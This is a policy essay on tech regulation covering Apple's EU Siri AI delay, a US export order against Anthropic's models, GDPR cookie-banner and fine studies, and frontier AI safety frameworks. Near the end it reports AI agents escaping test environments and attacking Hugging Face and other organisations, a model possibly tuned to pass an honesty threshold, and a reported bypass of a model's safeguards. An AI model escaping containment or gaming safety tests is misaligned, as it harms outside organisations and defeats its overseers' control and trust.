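Critics think Apple is using its customers to put pressure on Brussels. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* ("Siri AI (not) in Europe"), found Apple's unusually sharp press release more remarkable than the delay, and read it as an attempt to settle early who would get the blame. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* ("Siri AI not in Europe for at least five more months"), reported that Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, suspects Apple expects unhappy customers to push the Commission into changing its position. Apple has not confirmed this.

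An invented example shows why the theory is plausible but hard to prove. Suppose a new assistant would add 3 a year to a phone maker's European profit, and opening it to rivals would cost 2 a year. A firm that took the rule as fixed would launch lawfully and earn 1 a year. Now suppose that holding back for a year raises the chance of a concession by 20 percentage points, and that the concession would save the firm the 2 a year for five years. The concession is worth 10, so the better chance is worth 2, while the year's delay costs only 1. The firm therefore withholds a product that it could sell lawfully and at a profit.

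A firm whose compliance cost was 4 a year and which could not make the feature profitable would look the same to an outsider. Public statements would not help tell the two firms apart, since either would blame the law. The terms on which the product comes back are more informative. Gurman's best case in early October was a further delay of about five months, bringing Siri AI to European iPhones around March 2027. Apple's own eighteen-month plan, counted from the autumn release, would have run into 2028. If Siri AI arrives in the spring with full access for rivals, Apple was able to comply much faster than it proposed, but if it arrives with a grace period for Apple, the delay will have won that concession.

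Withholding one feature costs Apple very little, because Europeans still buy iPhones. If the firm in the example earned 100 a year in Europe, leaving for a year would cost it 100 for an expected gain of 2. Legislators should therefore take a threat to delay a feature more seriously than a threat to leave the EU. They should also consider who would miss the product. The newspaper chains that blocked European readers in 2018 lost almost nothing, but they had no leverage because few European voters noticed.

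The Commission has its own interest in this dispute, since an exemption for Apple would invite a request from every other gatekeeper. On its citizens' page, it answers a question about retaliation by saying that the EU faced similar opposition over the GDPR and held its course without severe economic consequences. That is broadly true of the GDPR, although the fall in new apps was a real loss. The comparison is less reassuring for AI assistants, because Europeans who want the most capable one on their phones may already have fewer choices. Tim Cook of Apple and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but three months later there was still no date.

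### The American order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department relied on export controls, the laws that restrict transfers of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as unprecedented because the order targeted the mere use of a model.

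According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the company's reply that the risk was no different from that of models already on sale, and that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government has not published the order, so outsiders cannot weigh its evidence.

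American users lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. In form this is over-gating. Anthropic was in a similar position to a chatbot company that cannot tell which users are children, except that Anthropic had no time to build a check.

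Access returned in stages. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day, ending a nineteen-day episode. Lutnick's reported remarks do not identify the safeguards, so it is difficult to judge whether anyone was safer on 1 July than on 12 June.

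This case should not count as evidence of how firms choose, since Anthropic objected and then obeyed, but it may still affect what other developers do. A June executive order had explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence for frontier models, and the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that the directive imposed just such an approval regime. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the government had still not released its framework for reviewing models or disclosed which models it covers. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This was formally a choice, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight and had little reason to refuse.

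### Sorting the cases by law

| Product or practice | Place | Law | Who decided | How long | What changed before it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | GDPR | Regulator | A few weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age check |
| DeepSeek | Italy | GDPR | Regulator | Still banned in March 2026 | Has not returned |
| Meta's training on public posts | EU and neighbouring states | GDPR | Meta, under pressure from the regulator | June 2024 to May 2025 | Clearer notices, easier objection, filters |
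| X's training of Grok on public posts | EU | GDPR | X, facing a court application | Permanent | Has not resumed |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | EU | DMA | Apple | Since the autumn 2026 release | Talks continued in October |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Worldwide | US export controls | US government | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Government review, unspecified safeguards |

Of the five European cases, four arose under data protection law, one under competition law, and none under the AI Act. This supports the hypothesis that older laws have caused most of the EU's delays. The AI Act could still delay launches, since most of its duties are too recent to have kept many products out and its high-risk duties have not begun to apply.

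These cases are also the ones that made headlines. Reporters cover a regulator's ban or a quarrel with Apple, but not a small company that quietly leaves Europe off its launch list. Some of those small companies may be worried about the AI Act. The early response to the Act's transparency duties is mildly encouraging, since large developers such as Google and Anthropic watermarked their models' text rather than leaving Europe.

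The study of language model launches that Euronews reported on also attributed delays to data protection rules, consistent with the table. An average launch delay can be misleadingly low if it leaves out products that have not arrived, such as Siri AI. Suppose six of ten new products launch in Europe and the United States on the same day, three reach Europe six months late, and one is still missing after a year. The average delay among the nine that arrived is two months. Counting the missing product's twelve months so far raises the average to three months, and it will keep rising until that product arrives.

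Comparing Britain with the EU can help show which law delayed a product. Britain kept the GDPR's rules almost unchanged when it left the EU, but the DMA and the AI Act do not apply there. If a product is late in both France and Britain, data protection is a likely cause. If it is late only in France, the more likely causes are the newer EU laws or differences in how regulators enforce the same privacy rules. Siri AI fits the second pattern, because Apple's notice covers the 27 EU member states but not Britain. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese users also have to wait, so comparing the EU only with the United States would make it look more exceptional than it is.

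## Real risk reduction under privacy law

The changes OpenAI made before ChatGPT returned to Italy in 2023 were easy to see, but it is much harder to find out whether Italians were safer afterwards. Most research on privacy law has the same difficulty.

Evidence that a law reduced risk can show that a measure exists, that a firm's conduct changed, or that harm fell. The German weather app WetterOnline illustrates the difference. The Vienna privacy group noyb, which brings cases against companies and regulators, reports in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the app shared users' data with hundreds of companies, including, in early 2025, locations precise enough to reveal someone's home, workplace or visit to a military base. Some of the data ended up for sale. If the app added a button for refusing data sharing, a measure would exist. If it then stopped sending out the locations of people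 who refused, its conduct would have changed. Harm would fall only if strangers could no longer buy a record of those people's movements, and they might still get one from another app.

Most studies measure only firms' conduct, because researchers can count buttons, cookies and gigabytes of data but have no record of the people harmed when a stalker or an employer used tracked data. These studies therefore show real risk reduction only if less tracking means less harm, which is a reasonable assumption when tracking falls a lot but less so when it falls a little.

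### The spread of the refusal button

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs old pages from 11,364 websites in 30 countries at 25 dates from September 2018 to September 2024. The researchers started with HTTPArchive, which stores the files that millions of websites send to a browser. It occasionally misses files that a consent banner needs to load, so they fetched those from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. They then opened each page in a browser cut off from the live web, and a program looked for a banner, translated its text and sorted its buttons.

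The program found a banner on 2,479 of the sites throughout the six years. The number of these sites that let visitors either accept or reject cookies rose from 73 (2.94%) in September 2018 to 760 (30.66%) in September 2024. The largest increases were during 2022 and in the first nine months of 2024. Dimova and colleagues are unsure what caused the later increase, but suggest it may have been guidance that the European Data Protection Board issued in October 2023.

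The method caught only 53.2% of the banners that the researchers found when they checked 500 websites by hand. HTTPArchive also visits from the United States, where some sites show no banner, although that made a fairly small difference in a test. The undercount may distort the trend, because the missed banners may differ from the others. They included banners from Cookiebot and OneTrust, two suppliers whose customers offered refusal more often than average in 2024, and the share of suppliers' banners that the method missed grew from 41% to 50% over the period. The true figure for 2024 may therefore be higher than 31%.

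A refusal button is also only a proxy for compliance. The program counted a button on any screen of the banner, although few visitors go past the first, and ignored differences in size and colour. It also did not test whether refusing worked. Bouhoula and colleagues found that about 65% of sites with a way to refuse probably kept collecting data after visitors refused. If that rate held for Dimova and colleagues' sites, which is a guess because the samples differ, only about 11% of them would offer a refusal and obey it. Such studies report sixfold or tenfold improvements, but these can start from rates close to zero.

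### Guidance and enforcement across countries

Dimova and colleagues compared countries to see what had moved website owners. The share of banners with a refusal option was higher where the regulator had published guidance on cookie banners (a correlation of 0.62) and where it had brought more cases about cookies (0.42). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between countries that goes with the other factor, so guidance accounts for about 38% of it and cases for about 18%. Some of the countries behind these averages fit the pattern badly:

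| Country | Banners with a refusal option, September 2024 | Cookie cases recorded | Guidance published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | 2020 |
| Austria | 44.4% | 19 | 2023 |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | None | None |
| France | 42.0% | 43 | 2020 |
| Belgium | 31.0% | 34 | 2023 |
| Greece | 20.7% | 4 | 2020 |
| Lithuania | 14.1% | None | None |

Slovakia had no recorded enforcement but did as well as Spain. Dimova and colleagues think pressure may spill over from more active countries. This is plausible, but it would mean the countries are not separate experiments.

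There are other reasons to doubt that the correlations show cause and effect. A country whose citizens care about privacy may have both a busy regulator and conscientious website owners, even if neither influences the other. The comparison covers only 23 countries, so a few unusual ones can shift the result. The count of cases comes from GDPRhub, a wiki that noyb runs with volunteers, so a regulator may seem more active in a country where volunteers record more of its cases. The test also recorded whether guidance existed but not when it appeared, and Austria and Belgium published theirs after most of the six years had passed.

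### The French fines

France is a better test, because its regulator acted on a known date. In the last two days of 2021, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million after finding that google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them (CNIL 2022). According to Hunton's *CNIL fines Big Tech companies 210 million euros for cookie violations*, CNIL gave both companies three months to offer French users an equally easy way to refuse, after which they would owe €100,000 for each day of delay. CNIL could handle the case itself instead of leaving it to Ireland, because the rules on cookies come from the ePrivacy Directive, which has no system of lead authorities.

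By March 2022, 16% more of the French websites in Dimova and colleagues' sample had a refusal option, and another 22% had one by September. Between those months, Google announced a new banner, which it introduced across the EU. The gain across all 30 countries during 2022 was 7.5%, so French website owners were responding to more than a general trend.

The French websites may have been responding to CNIL's formal notices rather than to Google's fine. CNIL had sent notices to more than 90 organisations of various sizes, according to Data Protection Report's *Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting cookies* (2022), and the owner of a small website may worry more about getting one than about what happens to Google. The French sample was also small, with 81 sites that had a banner throughout. One of the researchers works at CNIL, which is some reason to look for other explanations of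 the regulator's success.

Dimova and colleagues saw no similar jump after CNIL issued guidance on cookie banners in 2020, or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. This fits poorly with the comparison between countries, in which guidance mattered more than cases. Website owners may need guidance to know what a lawful banner looks like, but still wait to build one until the regulator has punished somebody.

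The size of the penalties can't fully explain Google's response. France had already fined Google €100 million in December 2020 over similar practices (DW, *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies*, 2022), but Google still did not make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. Ignoring the new order for a year would have cost another €36.5 million, which Google could easily have paid. It may have expected the next fine to be larger, or other countries to follow France. An order that specifies a change and a deadline is also harder to treat as a cost of doing business than a fine for past conduct.

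### Letters from a pressure group

On 31 May 2021 noyb sent more than 500 companies a warning and a draft complaint about their cookie banners. noyb (2021) reported that the companies corrected 42% of the violations within 30 days. Dimova and colleagues describe the 42% as a share of websites, but only 18% of the companies had fixed every violation. noyb filed formal complaints against the other 422.

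Of the companies at fault on each point, 68% removed pre-ticked boxes and 42% added a way to refuse, but only 22% stopped claiming that a "legitimate interest" let them track people without consent, and 18% made consent as easy to withdraw as to give. The Court of Justice had already ruled against pre-ticked boxes, so companies complied most where the law was clearest. Easy withdrawal also threatens the income from everyone who has already accepted. All 36 large sites that noyb had reviewed by hand, including Amazon, Google and Facebook, refused to settle.

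Some companies told noyb informally that they feared competitors would keep breaking the law. The payoff formula has no term for this. A news site may lose advertisers if it stops tracking while its rivals continue, but advertisers have fewer places to go if every news site stops. Other companies wanted a ruling from a regulator before they spent anything.

That ruling could take years. Belgium's authority dismissed 16 of noyb's complaints in June 2025 (Clifford Chance, *Belgian DPA decision on NOYB cookie complaints*, 2025). In May 2026 the European Data Protection Board ordered it to judge a similar complaint against the public broadcaster VRT on its merits (EDPB, 2026). A complaint against the cosmetics company Estée Lauder, from a second round in 2022, ended in February 2026 with an order to get consent for certain cookies. The company had argued that a footer link was a good enough way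 to refuse cookies (noyb, *C037-11961 Estee Lauder Cosmetics GmbH*).

noyb picked websites that were breaking the rules and had no comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway. Still, 30 days is a short time for over a thousand corrections to happen by coincidence. A letter costs little to send, and it reaches owners who had simply never looked at their banner, the kind of firm that Scholz's research on workplace inspections would lead one to expect.

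### The suppliers of banners

Consent management platforms did little to improve consent banners, although they could have corrected thousands at once. Their share of the websites in the sample rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024, but refusal options spread at a similar pace on sites that used a platform and on sites that built their own banner. No major platform brought all its customers into compliance. Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners drove the improvement. This is consistent with the platforms' incentives, since they compete for customers who want visitors to accept, and regulators have mostly pursued those customers.

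There is some evidence against this conclusion. Cookiebot's customers made their largest move towards refusal buttons between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general rise, possibly because of something the company did. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners had a refusal option, compared with 27% of the banners that owners built themselves and 13% of those from Cookies Consent, a free tool. Cookies Consent supplied more than half of the sites that used a platform in 2018 and about 6% in 2024. Owners who replaced it with a fuller service may have got a better banner with it, or may have switched because they had already decided to comply. Either way, the study is not evidence against Nouwens and colleagues' proposal to regulate the suppliers directly, because the suppliers were under little pressure to change.

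### Tracking on news sites

In *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues measured how much tracking websites do, which banner studies don't show. They also tested the advertising industry's prediction that less tracking would mean less free journalism. They followed nearly 1,000 news and media websites in the United States and five European countries between April 2017 and November 2019, and used difference-in-differences to compare the American and European sites.

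Tracking fell on both sides of the Atlantic after the GDPR took effect, then rose again within months. On European websites it settled below its pre-GDPR level, according to the press release *How EU's data protection regulation affected news and media websites* (2025). The researchers found no significant effect on how much the European sites published, their visitor numbers, readers' reactions on social media or the number of sites that closed. Page views per visitor fell slightly.

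The fall in tracking looks like real risk reduction with almost no harm to readers, but the 2022 draft by Lefrere and colleagues suggests that readers lost little because the sites with the most at stake gave up little. The websites that cut tracking most, and for longest, had few European visitors and so little to lose. Those that depended on Europeans either made no measurable change, for example by claiming a legitimate interest, or rebuilt their data collection after a few months. They may therefore have had little reason to cut their journalism. YouTube's children's channels, by contrast, lost personalised advertising altogether and did cut their output.

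American websites were an imperfect comparison group because they had reduced tracking as well. If the GDPR harmed both groups, comparing them would understate the harm. The data also end in 2019, when hardly any banners had a refusal button. The study is good evidence that the industry's forecasts were wrong about the law as websites first applied it, but weaker evidence about what would happen if most visitors could refuse tracking in one click and the sites complied.

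Aridor and colleagues found that a company collecting data on online travel customers observed 12.5% fewer of them after the GDPR, probably because people had opted out. Not being observed by a tracker is closer to actual protection than being offered an opt-out button. However, the study covers only one company in one industry.

### Data that firms stopped storing

The GDPR also covers internal data, such as a factory's personnel records. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used a large cloud-computing provider's monthly records of how much data each customer stored and how much computing it did from 2015 to 2021. They compared firms that operated only within the EU with similar firms that operated only within the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than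 they would have if they had followed the American trend.

To estimate what the law cost, the researchers worked backwards from the balance between data and computing, using a model in which

Data ÷ computing ∝ (price of data ÷ price of computing)^(−σ)

Here σ measures how easily a firm can substitute data and computing for each other. At σ = 1, a 10% rise in the relative price of data would reduce the ratio of data to computing by about 9%. The estimates ran from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software, so firms can hardly swap the two, and even a modest fall in the ratio implies a large rise in the cost of data. The researchers estimated that the GDPR raised this cost by 22% on average, as a tax of that size on data would. For a software company the figure was 28%, which on its own would reduce the data it held per unit of computing by about 10%. Total production costs rose far less,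 by between 0.08% and 0.62% depending on the industry, because data is a small part of what most firms spend.

The fall in stored data is the best evidence that the GDPR changed conduct beyond websites. The result held when the researchers excluded web services, when they excluded firms with several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups. However, the sample leaves out multinational companies, which hold much of the most sensitive data. The study also measures data in gigabytes, so deleting a folder of product videos registers as a larger reduction than deleting a list of patients. Deletion should reduce the damage from breaches, because thieves can't steal records that a firm no longer has, but the reduction would be 26% only if firms deleted sensitive records in the same proportion as other data.

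Official breach figures would not settle whether privacy law reduced real risk. The GDPR made firms notify the authorities of breaches, so a rise in reports after 2018 could mean more breaches or just more reporting. A better test would track a harm that people experience whether or not a firm reports it, such as identity fraud, and compare customers of firms that cut their data heavily with customers of firms that did not. Demirer and colleagues say they measured costs and not the benefits of privacy.

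### Fines that nobody has collected

Critics of the GDPR point out that its largest penalties have mostly gone uncollected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by April 2026 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to its *Fines*. A single €17 million payment by Meta made up most of that. Every fine above €17 million was under appeal, but the commission had collected from most of the councils, banks and health bodies it had fined. Irish law makes a fine payable only once a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the court decides.

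Much of the sum that people quote as proof of the GDPR's severity is tied up in Irish appeals. Ireland's total in GDPR fines is almost four times that of France, which ranks second in Europe, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*. The Irish total reached about €4.5 billion in September 2026, after a €403 million fine against Google for its handling of location data, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Google had challenged that fine by November. LinkedIn was fined €310 million in October 2024, and two years later the courts were still dealing with preliminary issues, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

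Many of these cases have been on hold pending one about WhatsApp, which Ireland fined €225 million in 2021. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that WhatsApp may challenge the European Data Protection Board's part in the decision (*The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021*, 2026). It sent the case back to a lower court, which has not yet decided whether WhatsApp is right. The Irish commission told The Irish Times that it considers none of its fines uncollectable (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026).

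Delay alone weakens a fine less than these figures suggest. If WhatsApp earns 5% a year on its money (an illustrative rate), owes no interest and pays in 2027, the fine costs it as much as paying €168 million in 2021, about three-quarters of the original amount. The chance of winning in court reduces a fine's cost more. If the courts annul half of such fines, the expected cost drops to €84 million, and a company deciding in 2021 whether to change its product could reasonably have used that figure.

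Some fines go unpaid. Clearview AI, an American company that has gathered more than 60 billion photographs from the internet for facial recognition, owes about €100 million to the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities. According to noyb's annual report, the company did not contest those decisions and ignores them because the authorities have found no way to collect from a firm outside Europe. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could put Clearview's executives at personal risk when they travel to Europe.

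noyb calculates that 1.3% of cases end in a fine. This rate differs from p in the payoff formula, because many complaints have no merit and most violations never become a case, but it helps explain why owners waited for a letter addressed to them. Part of the problem is a lack of resources. noyb sent about half of its 2021 complaints through Austria's small authority, which announced in September 2025 that budget cuts would force it to restrict its work. An EU regulation meant to speed up cross-border cases will apply from April 2027, but noyb expects it to add complexity instead.

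A company that hasn't paid its fine may still have changed its conduct, because a regulator can also order it to alter its product, as CNIL did. But an order may not hold up in court either. In June 2026 an Irish court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending transfers of Europeans' data to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). For users worried about who can read their data, the order was probably more important than the fine.

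### Less tracking and a larger share for Google

The GDPR may also have strengthened the companies that track people most. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy & Market Concentration* (2019, revised 2023), found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors after the law took effect, and that the vendor market became more concentrated. Peukert and colleagues, cited in Lefrere and colleagues' draft, similarly found that small vendors lost market share while large ones such as Google gained it.

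The same decision can reduce tracking and increase concentration. Suppose that 90 of 100 websites use Google's tracker and ten small trackers are on 10 sites each, for a total of 190 installations, 47% of them Google's. The owners then review their suppliers and keep the ones they know best, which leaves Google on 88 sites and each small tracker on 7. The total falls by 17%, to 158, while Google's share rises to 56% even though it lost two sites. Visitors encounter fewer trackers, but a larger share of those that remain belongs to a company that can combine the data with their searches and the videos they watch.

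Whether people are better off depends on the harm. With fewer vendors, there are fewer places from which a location history can leak or go on sale, as WetterOnline's did. Someone who mainly fears a single company knowing too much has gained very little. Larger firms also have an advantage in compliance. Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised the cost of data less for them than for smaller firms.

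Part of the concentration was temporary. Lefrere and colleagues saw numerous trackers return to European news sites several months after the law took effect, which also reversed some of the privacy gain. The market for consent banners has become more concentrated. In 2024 OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google's own tool supplied about 60% of the websites that used a consent platform, although Google's count may include sites that use only its software for dealing with ad blockers. A regulator that wanted to correct most of those banners would now have to deal with three companies.

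## Safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models

Regulators of the most capable AI models have only a few firms to watch, just as three suppliers dominate the market for consent banners. By November 2025 at least twelve developers had published or announced a frontier AI safety framework, a policy for testing, monitoring and controlling their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review for governments. The first frameworks were voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders to follow theirs, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. The EU, California and New York have since turned such promises into legal duties.

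### Checking a firm against its own document

The EU AI Act sets out the duties of developers of models with systemic risk, such as reporting serious incidents, only in general terms. The details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of such models. Those who sign it must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and the Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

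California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Developers must also publish a summary of their assessment of such risks before releasing a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the website TensorFeed. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them.

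Under all three laws, the regulator compares a firm's conduct with a document the firm wrote. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of California's law that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The EU gives firms less discretion because the code sets out what a framework must cover.

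A developer in California decides what to promise in its safety framework, whereas a website owner must meet the GDPR's definition of valid consent for cookies. Each precise promise is another the developer can break, so a vaguer framework lowers p, the chance of a fine in the payoff formula, without lowering the harm.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion and Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $600 million for Anthropic, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. If fines influence these firms at all, the EU's should influence them more.

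### Who signed the Code

In August 2025 the European Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 its list had 21 names, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The Commission says signatories may withdraw at any time, but the four companies Kroet named are all still on the list. The number of signatures is weak evidence about safety, since most of the 21 do not build models in the systemic-risk class and the safety chapter places no duties on them.

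Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, which covers the gravest risks. It refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, which affect how it gathers training data. xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business. It must still comply with the Act's own duties on transparency and copyright, and prove its compliance by other means.

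Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. No Chinese developer is among the initial signatories. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. For a firm that already had a framework, signing probably took little extra effort and made the regulator easier to predict, so it is weak evidence that the firm planned to change anything.

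### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed assessment of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

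These low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which SaferAI had helped to develop. AI developers have also had only a few years to learn from accidents, whereas nuclear engineers have had decades. But a company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so inexperience does not explain the whole gap. The gap was widest on governance, which firms can improve without new science. Most of the companies did not describe an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

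The wording of these frameworks would give a regulator the most trouble. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development, and nobody can show that a firm broke a promise to consider something. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the firm would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" with no measurable meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power.

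The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a firm with a poor document may still have excellent engineers. The scores also predate SB 53, and two of the most important developers have since written separate documents for that law.

### One document for the law and another for the company

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy, dropping its core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not keep such commitments alone while its competitors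 were "blazing ahead".

OpenAI made a similar division in May. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one the EU's code requires. It describes three tiers of capability for most risks. In the section on safety measures, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures fitted to the model's capability but does not assign particular ones to each tier. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and covers practices that go beyond the law.

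Under SB 53, at least, the state can hold these firms only to the weaker text. There is a fair defence of this arrangement: developers are still learning which tests and safeguards work, and a company that could be fined for breaking an ambitious promise would make fewer of them. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards because the technology is changing too fast for legislators.

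Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators should not write the technical rules and proposes following American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Independent audits alone would achieve little, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed a document designed to be easy to follow. New York City's hiring law has the same defect because it sets no minimum result for its audits.

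### Whether firms keep their promises

Firms kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. One study, which the 2025 safety report cites, found that they did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. A mark on an image is something outsiders can look for, whereas a company's defences against theft are hidden from them. The Midas Project has since collected several cases in which a developer seems to have departed from its own framework:

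| Developer and model | The firm's own rule | What the Midas Project alleges | The firm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | No release if the model lies more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty | It scored 71.9% | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour once a model's hacking ability is "high" | It released the model without them | The rule applies only if the model can also work alone for long periods |
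| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | New risk evaluations after a material gain in performance | It pointed to evaluations of an older model | Those evaluations applied, and additional ones confirmed that the model was safe |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (June to September 2026) | A risk tier for each model in four categories | It published no tiers | It is confident that it complies with SB 53 |

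xAI's case came before SB 53 applied, so the company could break its promise but not that law. It later released another model that scored 49%, just inside its limit. That could reflect a more honest model, or a company working towards the number, as the simulated firms in He's study did.

OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that its rule required extra safeguards only when hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. That criticism holds even on OpenAI's reading, because a safeguard triggered by an ability the firm can't reliably measure may never take effect.

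COPPA's actual knowledge test gives websites a similar reason not to find out whether a user is a child. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

OpenAI has a better legal defence on the missing tiers than the allegation suggests. Its framework commits it to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of those for loss of control as exploratory, and has none yet for harmful manipulation. The company also assessed Astra under its voluntary framework and gave it the highest rating for hacking ability, but the Midas Project says that framework has no category for loss of control. Two of the three releases came before or around the time OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped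 from a test. Astra came weeks later, when the risk was obvious, and OpenAI still published no tier for it.

In February, the California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The 2026 safety report says outside checks are scarce because the frameworks are new, little information is public and standard audits are lacking. The Midas Project's allegations are therefore among the best evidence on whether firms comply, though the group campaigns on the issue and can see only what the companies publish.

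### Agents that left the test environment

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI agent had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

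The AI Office had been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August. Both companies voluntarily gave it documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

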